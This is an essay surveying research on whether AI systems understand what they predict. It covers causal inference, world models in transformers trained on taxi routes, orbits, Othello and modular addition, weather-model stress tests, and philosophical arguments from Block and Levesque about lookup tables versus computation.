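An experiment with the tape distinguishes the first factory from the other two, but it can still leave open what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose that in the first factory the light is on and the pump is running. If the sensor follows the light nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, it must have followed the light this time, so the pump would not have been running if the light had been off. But if the sensor follows the light eight times in ten, sticks at "run" one time in ten and sticks at "stop" one time in ten, the pump would have been running anyway in one out of nine such cases. Both sensors run the pump with probability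 0.9 when somebody forces the light on and 0.1 when somebody forces it off, so no experiment on the light and pump alone can distinguish them.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) sort questions into three levels: what one would observe, what would follow if one did something, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. They proved, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every causal system, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to answer every question at the level above. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any reasonably spread-out range of systems has zero probability of being an exception.

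The theorem concerns what data can settle without further assumptions. A technician who can see the factory's wiring has more than the data to go on, and knows at once what the tape will do. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a program trained on text can learn about causes, because text is full of reports of what people did and what happened next. Predicting the results section of a drug trial, for example, means predicting the outcome of an intervention. But the theorem does show that predicting passive records, however accurately, does not in general imply knowledge of causes.

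A test of whether someone understands *why* something happens should require correct answers about interventions. Someone who expects the tape to start the pump in the second factory has cause and effect reversed, even if her forecasts are perfect. A verbal explanation is weaker evidence, because a student or a chatbot can repeat Newton's explanation from a book, but answering the question about the doubled sun requires some reasoning. This requirement doesn't suit every subject. Nobody can intervene on the prime numbers, and the nearest equivalent in mathematics is to change an assumption and follow the consequences through a proof.

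### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network that learns routes from examples can predict very well and still fail when something disturbs the route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a string of tokens giving the start, the destination and a compass direction for every step. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

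The networks then received pairs of points that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. Almost every direction they gave was a legal turn.

Making legal moves can be poor evidence of understanding. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect-4 in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are hardly ever full. The researchers therefore added a consistency test, which checks whether a network accepts the same onward routes for two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets and are going to the same place. On a scale where the real map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10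 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

When the researchers drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They also drew a map from real routes, with errors added at the same rate as the network's. This map was much better, so occasional errors do not explain the result. Keyon Vafa said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that "the AI is essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

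The practical test measured how well the networks handled detours. At each step, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's next turn with a random legal one, and the network had to continue to the destination from there. When the chance of replacement was 1 per cent, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random routes did far better, with 97 per cent of its routes valid when the chance was 50 per cent and 74 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

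This difference fits the example of the light and the pump. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, but random routes do, because chance rather than a plan determines each turn, much as in an experiment. The network trained on random routes therefore had the results of many interventions in its training data, and it handled interventions better than the network trained on shortest routes.

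The study also tested chatbots of the time on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 for consistency. The results are too old to show what chatbots can do now, but they show that a model can solve every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating and still be inconsistent when the clues leave several seatings open.

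Later work changed the interpretation of the taxi result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to also predict its own next internal state, and obtained a map visibly closer to the real one. Part of the trouble therefore came from how the original networks were trained. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) challenged the result more directly by reanalyzing the wandering network. Examining and altering the network's internal activity revealed a highly faithful map of Manhattan, which the network uses to navigate. The paper argues that a map drawn from the network's routes cannot show whether the internal map is bad or the network misuses a good one, for example by mistaking its current location.

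If the reanalysis is right, the wandering network meets Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding, because it has an internal model of the streets that helps it predict. But its routes still fail under heavy detours, so it lacks the robust competence that the functional criterion requires. Vafa's remark about constant reconstruction seems too strong for this network, though the detour results still hold.

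### Predicting orbits without finding the force

The orbit experiment repeats the step from Kepler to Newton with a neural network in place of the astronomers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict where the planets would go next. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

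The researchers tested whether the network had got from orbits to forces by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and asked it to predict the force at the others. A system that already worked with forces should need little help, but the predictions were poor. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on thousands of other solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and three left out distance.

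As a check, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same formula search then recovered Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was possible for a system that started from the right quantities.

They also ran a small test on three commercial models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt gave no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence about whether the models understood gravity, because they had to recognise an unlabelled quantity before they could use what they had learnt about it, and because the test covered only five solar systems.

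The main experiment is limited because its simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Without that pull, every planet follows a Kepler ellipse exactly, so a network could have scored perfectly by continuing ellipses. Learning Newton's law of gravity would not have improved that score, so it is not surprising that the network failed to learn it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar idea in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first looked for a technical fault in the original network, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no initial information about which tokens represented neighbouring positions. They could recover positions from the network's token representations only with an R² of about 0.86, and a network that represents distance so imprecisely can hardly compute a force that depends on distance squared. They replaced the tokens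 with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new network predicted orbits well, and its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), which suggests that it described orbits geometrically, as Kepler did.

To get Newton, they had to limit what the network could see to the last two positions. Two positions give a velocity, and from there the next position is approximately

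r(next) = 2r(now) − r(before) + A × (time step)²,

where A is the acceleration due to gravity. A network restricted in this way has too little of the orbit in view to fit an ellipse reliably, but it can calculate the force. The force was now readable from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when it could see 100 positions. But the networks that saw more positions predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, then, training for the best predictions led away from Newton. Liu and colleagues believe that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they offer this as speculation.

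The second reply disputes the measurement. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the solar system test and argues that fine-tuning destroyed the information it was meant to reveal. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun were pushing the planet away. When the researchers instead read the forces from the original network without retraining it, the correlation was above 0.85 for the planets where fine-tuning had failed, though the method still had trouble with Venus and Uranus. This weakens the claim that the network had no information about forces, but it does less to show that the network could use that information, which was what Vafa and colleagues wanted to know. Losing the information after a little more training also suggests that the network's grasp of gravity was weak.

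Data from too narrow a range of situations can't determine which law of force is correct. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a single circular orbit. A planet can travel round the same circle at the same speed under Newton's gravity, which weakens with distance, or under a spring-like pull, which strengthens with it. The two laws make different predictions if the planet is held still at twice the distance and released. It would fall back to the circle in about 17% of the time the original orbit takes under the spring-like pull, and about 41% under gravity. Finding out which law holds therefore requires moving the planet or observing one at a different distance.

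*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang and Priye, 2026) describes how a model that has learned from recorded motion may answer a question about a changed physical law by applying the law from its training. Wang and Priye built some general physics into their model, including a requirement that friction cannot create energy, and left it to learn the details. It predicted the effect of one unseen change 2 to 17 times better than a simpler model. But it needed to be given information about which part of the physics a change affects. Without that information, its errors were at least seven times larger than on familiar cases, and sometimes a billion times larger.

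### Weather models and storms they have not seen

Weather forecasting tests the same distinctions on a system that nobody designed as a test, and people's safety depends on the results. Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. Their forecasts have been very good. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, for instance, Google DeepMind's model made some of the most accurate forecasts of where storms would go, and it also predicted their strength well.

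Such a record could come from matching today's weather to similar days in the past. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024) by disturbing the atmosphere in Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. They started from long-term average conditions, which do not resemble the weather on any actual day. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. When they disturbed the winter jet stream over the North Pacific, it produced realistic storms with fronts. They altered the pressure field without altering the wind, and the two came back into balance over about six hours. They also placed an area of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if it was at least about 5 hectopascals deep at the start, and it did not grow when they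 removed the moisture from the air.

These are interventions, and the model's predictions matched what physics requires. The moisture result is the most informative, because air without any moisture is very far from anything in the training data, so a program that looked for similar days would have found none.

A different test gave a worse result. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then tested the second version on storms of Category 5, the strongest category. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as the full version, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the strongest ones accurately. When the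 researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible. Pangu-Weather handled unfamiliar arrangements of familiar processes, while FourCastNet failed when a familiar process became much more intense than in any of its training examples. Sun and colleagues expect other models with similar training to share this weakness, though they tested only FourCastNet. Average accuracy would not have revealed it, because such intense storms are too rare to affect the average much. A town planner who wants to know about the worst storm in five hundred years therefore can't rely on the model's good average accuracy.

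### Proofs that competence requires a world model

In these experiments, systems predicted well without being robustly competent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without internal representations of the world, because the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot that can see where it is going doesn't need a map. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved that, under certain conditions, sufficiently general competence requires a world model.

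*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, including goals of the form "do this or that", and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its permitted rate of failure.

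The conclusion is that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out the environment's probabilities. A robot and a stiff door show how. The door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, though the researcher does not know this. She gives the robot a choice of two goals: press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and have it open on more than k. If k is 50, a competent robot presses blue. If k is 90, it presses red. The switch comes at around 70, so the robot's choices have revealed how often the door opens. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

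|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, goals of 51 steps guarantee an estimate of that probability within 0.1 of the true value, and goals of 201 steps guarantee one within 0.05. An agent therefore needs more accurate information about the world to be competent over longer plans.

The proof does not cover agents that only have to produce a result at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent's choices need not contain any information about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how good it is. This exception may apply to Brooks's robots, since they mostly reacted to what was in front of them.

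Real agents also tend to fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Every agent did so in experiments with an artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities fairly accurately as long as the agents did well on average.

The world model in this theorem covers the results of the agent's own actions but may leave other causes undetermined. If the light and the pump are both part of the environment's state, an agent could pursue its goals perfectly without any information about which controls the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) deals with the harder case, in which the environment itself changes. Suppose somebody tapes the light on, announces this, and offers a ticket for 70 pence that pays £1 if the pump is running. In the first factory the ticket is worth 90 pence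 on average, so the agent should buy it. In the second it is worth 50 pence, so the agent should refuse. To decide correctly whichever factory it is in, an agent must have information about which device controls the other. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which keeps making near-optimal decisions after a wide enough range of such changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

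The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The agent must know what has changed, and its decision must not affect the other things that determine its reward, as is usually true of a bet or a diagnosis. Few systems, human or artificial, remain near-optimal across so many changes. Perhaps the theorem's most useful implication is that a system with no information about what causes what must fall short of near-optimal performance under at least one change.

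*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Oddly, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not always need a model of what lies behind its observations. Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof do not depend on how quickly they are reached, so moving at random is as good a way as any to reach them, and the result might not hold if time mattered.

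When Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that its pattern of choices encodes one. They did not prove that the agent consults the model when it plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy their conditions, and the researcher with the door could get her 70 per cent from it in the same way. Such a table is enough for somebody who cares only about performance. But Queloz and Beckmann require a model that helps the system make its predictions, which the theorem does not guarantee.

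## Systems that give the same answers by different means

A table of stored answers can score higher than a correct formula. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that answer questions about how far an object has fallen after a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a finite list of times and returns the entry that matches the question. EQUATION stores no distances and calculates them from

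d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. EQUATION loses marks because its formula ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's measurements include the effects of the air.

Many people would still say that EQUATION understands falling objects better. Experience can't explain the difference, since nobody supposes that either program feels anything. The example therefore raises an objection to the functional criterion that doesn't depend on any view about consciousness. Behaviour may not be enough for understanding, because it also matters how a system produces its answers.

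### What a score indicates

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two invented scientists who agree on all the facts. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, so LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode holds that performance is only evidence of understanding, and that the programs' code is better evidence than their scores. The code shows that only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

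Dr Benchmark can learn more by asking harder questions. If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION answers 11.0 metres. A programmer could let LOOK-UP draw a straight line between its entries for one and two seconds. Ignoring air resistance, these are 4.9 and 19.6 metres, so it would answer 12.25 metres, which is more than a metre too far. If the table had an entry for every thousandth of a second, its errors would be much harder to detect. But on the moon, where g is about 1.6, all its entries would be wrong. A programmer could correct EQUATION just by changing g, but nothing in LOOK-UP's table shows that multiplying every entry by the same number would correct it.

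A defender of the functional criterion can therefore prefer EQUATION without looking at any code. According to Chen and colleagues, AI researchers already treat benchmarks in roughly this way. They take a system's score as a sign of a more general ability, and they design new tests to find out how far that ability extends. On the functional view, the score indicates the ability, and the ability is understanding. Dr Decode would say that both are only signs of something inside the program.

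Comparing LOOK-UP with EQUATION can't settle this disagreement, because LOOK-UP is less capable as well as differently designed. To refute the view that abilities constitute understanding, a critic needs a system that has every relevant ability and still understands nothing.

### The machine that stores every conversation

Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), after first strengthening the view he meant to attack. Fooling a judge is a poor standard for intelligence, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and giving a stock reply, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Under Block's improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any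 sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever, and his argument applies to understanding with little change.

His argument depends on three premises: that a certain machine is possible, that it would have the capacity in the definition, and that it would have no intelligence.

The machine is possible because people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A very large, well-funded team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's contributions are always sensible. To make the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

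The machine has the capacity because it has a stored reply to everything. When somebody types "Good morning", it finds the stored conversations that begin with those words, picks one at random and types the second line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the person says.

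The premise that the machine has no intelligence is the most open to dispute. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block would still call the machine unintelligent even if the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, because all it does is match strings and copy them out.

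If the premises are true, the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. It does not require a system to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy but have very different psychological mechanisms from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing answers but may allow many others.

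A functionalist can reject the last premise and say that the machine is intelligent in a bizarre way. Nobody has met anything like it, so we should place only limited trust in our intuitions about it. One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Its behaviour is odd in at least one way, since it could not discuss this morning's news. Block answered that someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't discuss it either.

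### How large the table would have to be

The most common reply to Block is that his machine would be too large to exist. He considered this objection himself, starting from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

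In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque showed that the same problem arises for addition, a much simpler skill. He imagines a person in a room who can't add. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to return the sums. One possible aid, Book A, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on, then copies out the answer found at the last level without doing any addition.

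But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Levesque puts the number of atoms at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10⁸⁰. A partial table would not help, because even with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the most anyone could build, it would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a random list.

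Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know what the symbols stand for.

Book C lies in between. The person has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the book explains how to use it to add up the list, including how to carry. Levesque argues that this person is also adding, but in base ten billion instead of base ten. Everybody who learned arithmetic at school memorised a small table and a procedure for using it, so using a table doesn't show that somebody can't add. The relevant test is whether the procedure extends to longer lists and longer numbers. Books B and C need only slight changes for this, whereas Book A would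 have to grow ten billion times larger for each extra number in the list.

Levesque concludes that no physically possible book could produce these sums without adding. From this he argues that an unrestricted conversation in Chinese must be even harder to fake. This second step is less secure, because addition has an exact definition and nobody has a comparable one for conversation. Any compact procedure that always gives the right sum counts as adding, but a compact procedure for producing good replies might still exploit patterns of wording that have little to do with what the speakers mean.

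The size argument also applies to language models. In *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, the blogger jacktlab points out that a small version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15,000 billion tokens of text. At 16 bits per parameter, that leaves less than a hundredth of a bit for each token. The model can't be a table of its training text, so it must have compressed that text. But it could still have memorised some passages word for word, and the argument does not show which patterns it used to compress the rest.

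Goldstein and Stanovsky's reply that a finite memory runs out rests on the claim that a language has infinitely many meaningful texts. Block had already answered a version of this by noting that people die and nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years, so a person's actual competence is finite too. He adds that saying people would go on indefinitely with unlimited time and memory is a claim about the mechanism behind their conversation, which his opponents wanted to leave out. The table's rate of growth is a better reason to dismiss it than its finiteness. By Block's figures, each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, while a person can talk for another minute without a larger brain.

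Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible but said this didn't matter, because one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. If his opponents amend the definition to require sensible responses *without an explosive search*, they concede his point by placing a condition on the machine's internal processing.

No real system could store a reply for every possible conversation, so broad competence is excellent evidence that a system computes its answers. But that does not seem to make competence the same thing as understanding. Anyone who agrees that the conversation machine, which only looks up stored replies, understands nothing must therefore give up the strict form of the functional criterion. The machine gives much less reason to doubt real systems with such broad abilities, because they could not work as it does.

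Block also mentioned a simpler design, with a modest number of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. The size argument does not rule out this design. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) himself asked what follows when simple tricks produce a good imitation of a behaviour. Researchers have had to examine a neural network's internal workings to find out whether it is a bag of tricks.

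### Finding the board in an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

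In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data included no board or rules. The moves the model predicted were nearly always legal, even when the researchers left one opening out of the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and tested the model on games that began with it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what researchers have since found inside this network.

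Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network by *probing*. They ran many games through the network and, after each move, recorded the activity of the artificial neurons in one layer as a long list of numbers. They used the rules of the game to work out the state of the board after the same move. They then trained a separate small program, the probe, to predict from the numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty, and tested it on games it had not seen.

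The simplest kind of probe is linear. It calculates

w·x + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in the list x by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A high total means that the square is, say, black. Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT, while probes with an extra layer of their own got as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Sceptics could object that a more complicated probe may be finding something the network does not represent in any useful sense. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model. An expert could find the jet stream in its output, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

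Nanda and colleagues answered the objection the same year. They used linear probes to classify each disc as *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white, and the probes read almost every square correctly. The network had organised the board by ownership, which suits the rules better because they are the same for both players. The earlier probes for colour failed because a black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, and a single weighted sum cannot follow a label that swaps with every turn.

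A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, both teams edited the network's internal representation of the board. They chose a square, altered the network's activity so that the disc there changed colour or disappeared, and let the network continue its calculation. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Changing one square in Othello-GPT altered the available moves in the way the rules require, whereas changing one entry in a look-up table would alter only one answer.

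Later studies have extended and complicated these results. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found very similar internal boards in newer and larger language models that they had trained on the game. Beckmann and Queloz repeated part of the analysis and found that the network's internal codes for the squares form a grid much like the board. They treat this result cautiously because Li and colleagues had seen a weaker pattern of the same kind even with random data, and because nobody has shown that the network uses the grid.

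Othello-GPT also relies on rules of thumb. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it updates some squares with narrow local rules, such as one that applies only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It also has neurons that track how far the game has gone, and it favours edge moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that it depends less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then. The edits are strong evidence of a world model, but parts of that model seem to be a collection of narrow rules. Othello is also far simpler than most subjects, with only 64 squares and no hidden information.

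### Addition by table, by circle and by heuristics

In another experiment, a network changed from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The complete table has only 12,769 sums (113 × 113), and the researchers kept some back for testing.

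At first, the network memorised its training sums, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

The researchers worked out how it did this. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how quickly the points go round. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle. To add a and b, it combines their angles with the school formula

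cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible. The network needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing.

One circle is not precise enough to pick out the right answer. When k is 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The same answer scores −0.61 when k is 40. The circle with k = 40 gives 0.998 to an answer 65 places away, but that answer scores −0.89 when k is 1. The network used five circles and added their scores. Only the right answer scores well on all of them, so it gets the highest total.

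Nanda and colleagues also disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the circle method had formed while the network still relied on memorised sums. The network's accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, as the memorised sums faded. Until then, examining the network's internals revealed an ability that its answers did not yet show.

The experiment also shows a limit of Levesque's argument. A table of 12,769 sums is small enough to store, so size alone did not force the network to calculate. The network switched consistently from memorising to calculating only when the training included a penalty for large weights, which in effect penalised memorising.

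Large language models do ordinary addition less tidily. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 answered 36 + 59, researchers traced several parallel calculations. One put the sum at roughly 92, another determined that it ended in 95, and another that its last digit was 5. Together they gave the right answer. People summarise this finding by saying that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb.

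Whether this method counts as addition depends on how far it extends. Levesque would credit somebody with addition if the procedure worked for longer numbers with little change. Estimating the size and finding the last digit works for 36 + 59 because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. For two twenty-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within about five of the sum, which would make it almost exact. A system with only these heuristics should therefore do well on short sums and fail on long ones, which somebody could test.

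### Three tiers of understanding and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to argue that language models can understand, and that understanding comes in three tiers. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and each tier involves a different kind of connection.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways in which one thing can appear. The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. The network's activity pointed further in this direction when it processed photographs of the bridge or descriptions of it in several languages, and the feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature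 at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. As in Othello, the intervention shows that the model uses the feature. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a layer's activity into a few active features at a time. Critics have argued that some features found with this method are statistical artefacts, so a feature deserves more trust if changing it has the expected effect on the model's output than if it only has a plausible label.

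*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. When a model processes the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, certain layers add stored information, such as its location in San Francisco. Experiments that interfere with those layers support this account. These stored facts stay fixed after training, but a model can also track facts that change, as Othello-GPT does from one move to the next.

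*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The modular addition network is the main evidence. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a simpler mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed. It completes "Michael" with "Jordan" if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier, and it works equally well on random strings. They regard the induction head as only a step towards principled understanding, because it applies a general procedure without unifying any facts.

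The evidence that models learn principles is weaker than the evidence that they learn concepts. Researchers found the concept feature in a commercial model, but the clearest case of a principle comes from a one-layer network that learned a single task. Researchers have found other general mechanisms in large models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close a line of text is to its maximum length, but counting characters falls short of grasping a scientific principle.

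Beckmann and Queloz also deny that a large model belongs to a single tier. They call it a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, ranging from word-for-word memory to general rules. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that favours sports in general, including football, and another that goes from Jordan's name to basketball. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that these mechanisms are partly separable. When they removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs, it became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its logical reasoning ability.

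The mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other circuits that respond to the argument's content can override it. As a result, a model can contain the right rule and still give the wrong answer. The models they tested accepted "all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" more readily than an equally valid argument with the premises that apples are a kind of vegetation and vegetation is a kind of institution.

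People also use shortcuts and reject valid arguments with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike the models, can notice this and override the shortcut with a simple general principle. They conclude that even a good record across a broad range of questions does not show whether a model relies on a few general principles or many heuristics, and so does not justify the trust it would justify in a person. This warning is sensible for routine questions but less convincing for deliberately strange ones, because the models' answers to the arguments about apples were enough to expose the problem.

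### Whether the right internals are a further requirement

Most of this research is compatible with the functional criterion. A system can be tested on only a finite number of cases, and Chen and colleagues mention this as a reason to look inside it when predicting how it will do on new ones. The circle method showed that a network was about to succeed on unseen sums, and the heuristics in Claude 3.5 suggest where a system that relied on them would fail. Used in this way, the internals are evidence about the abilities that count as understanding under the functional criterion.

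The criterion fails only if two systems could match on every possible question and still differ in understanding. Block thinks they could, and Queloz and Beckmann's definition implies the same, because it requires a mental model. But a difference in method alone does not show a difference in understanding. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, or a million steps for 1,000-digit numbers. A method published in 1962 takes about n^1.58 steps, or roughly 57,000. Levesque points out that both are clearly multiplication. Any requirement about a system's internal workings should therefore exclude certain shortcuts, as Block's does, and not prescribe one correct design.

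For any complex subject, the shortcut that Block excluded is too large to build, and smaller shortcuts fail on some questions. In practice, then, requiring the right internal workings refines the functional criterion by leading examiners to ask the questions on which a shortcut would fail. As an account of what understanding is, however, this requirement replaces the strict form of the criterion with a different view.

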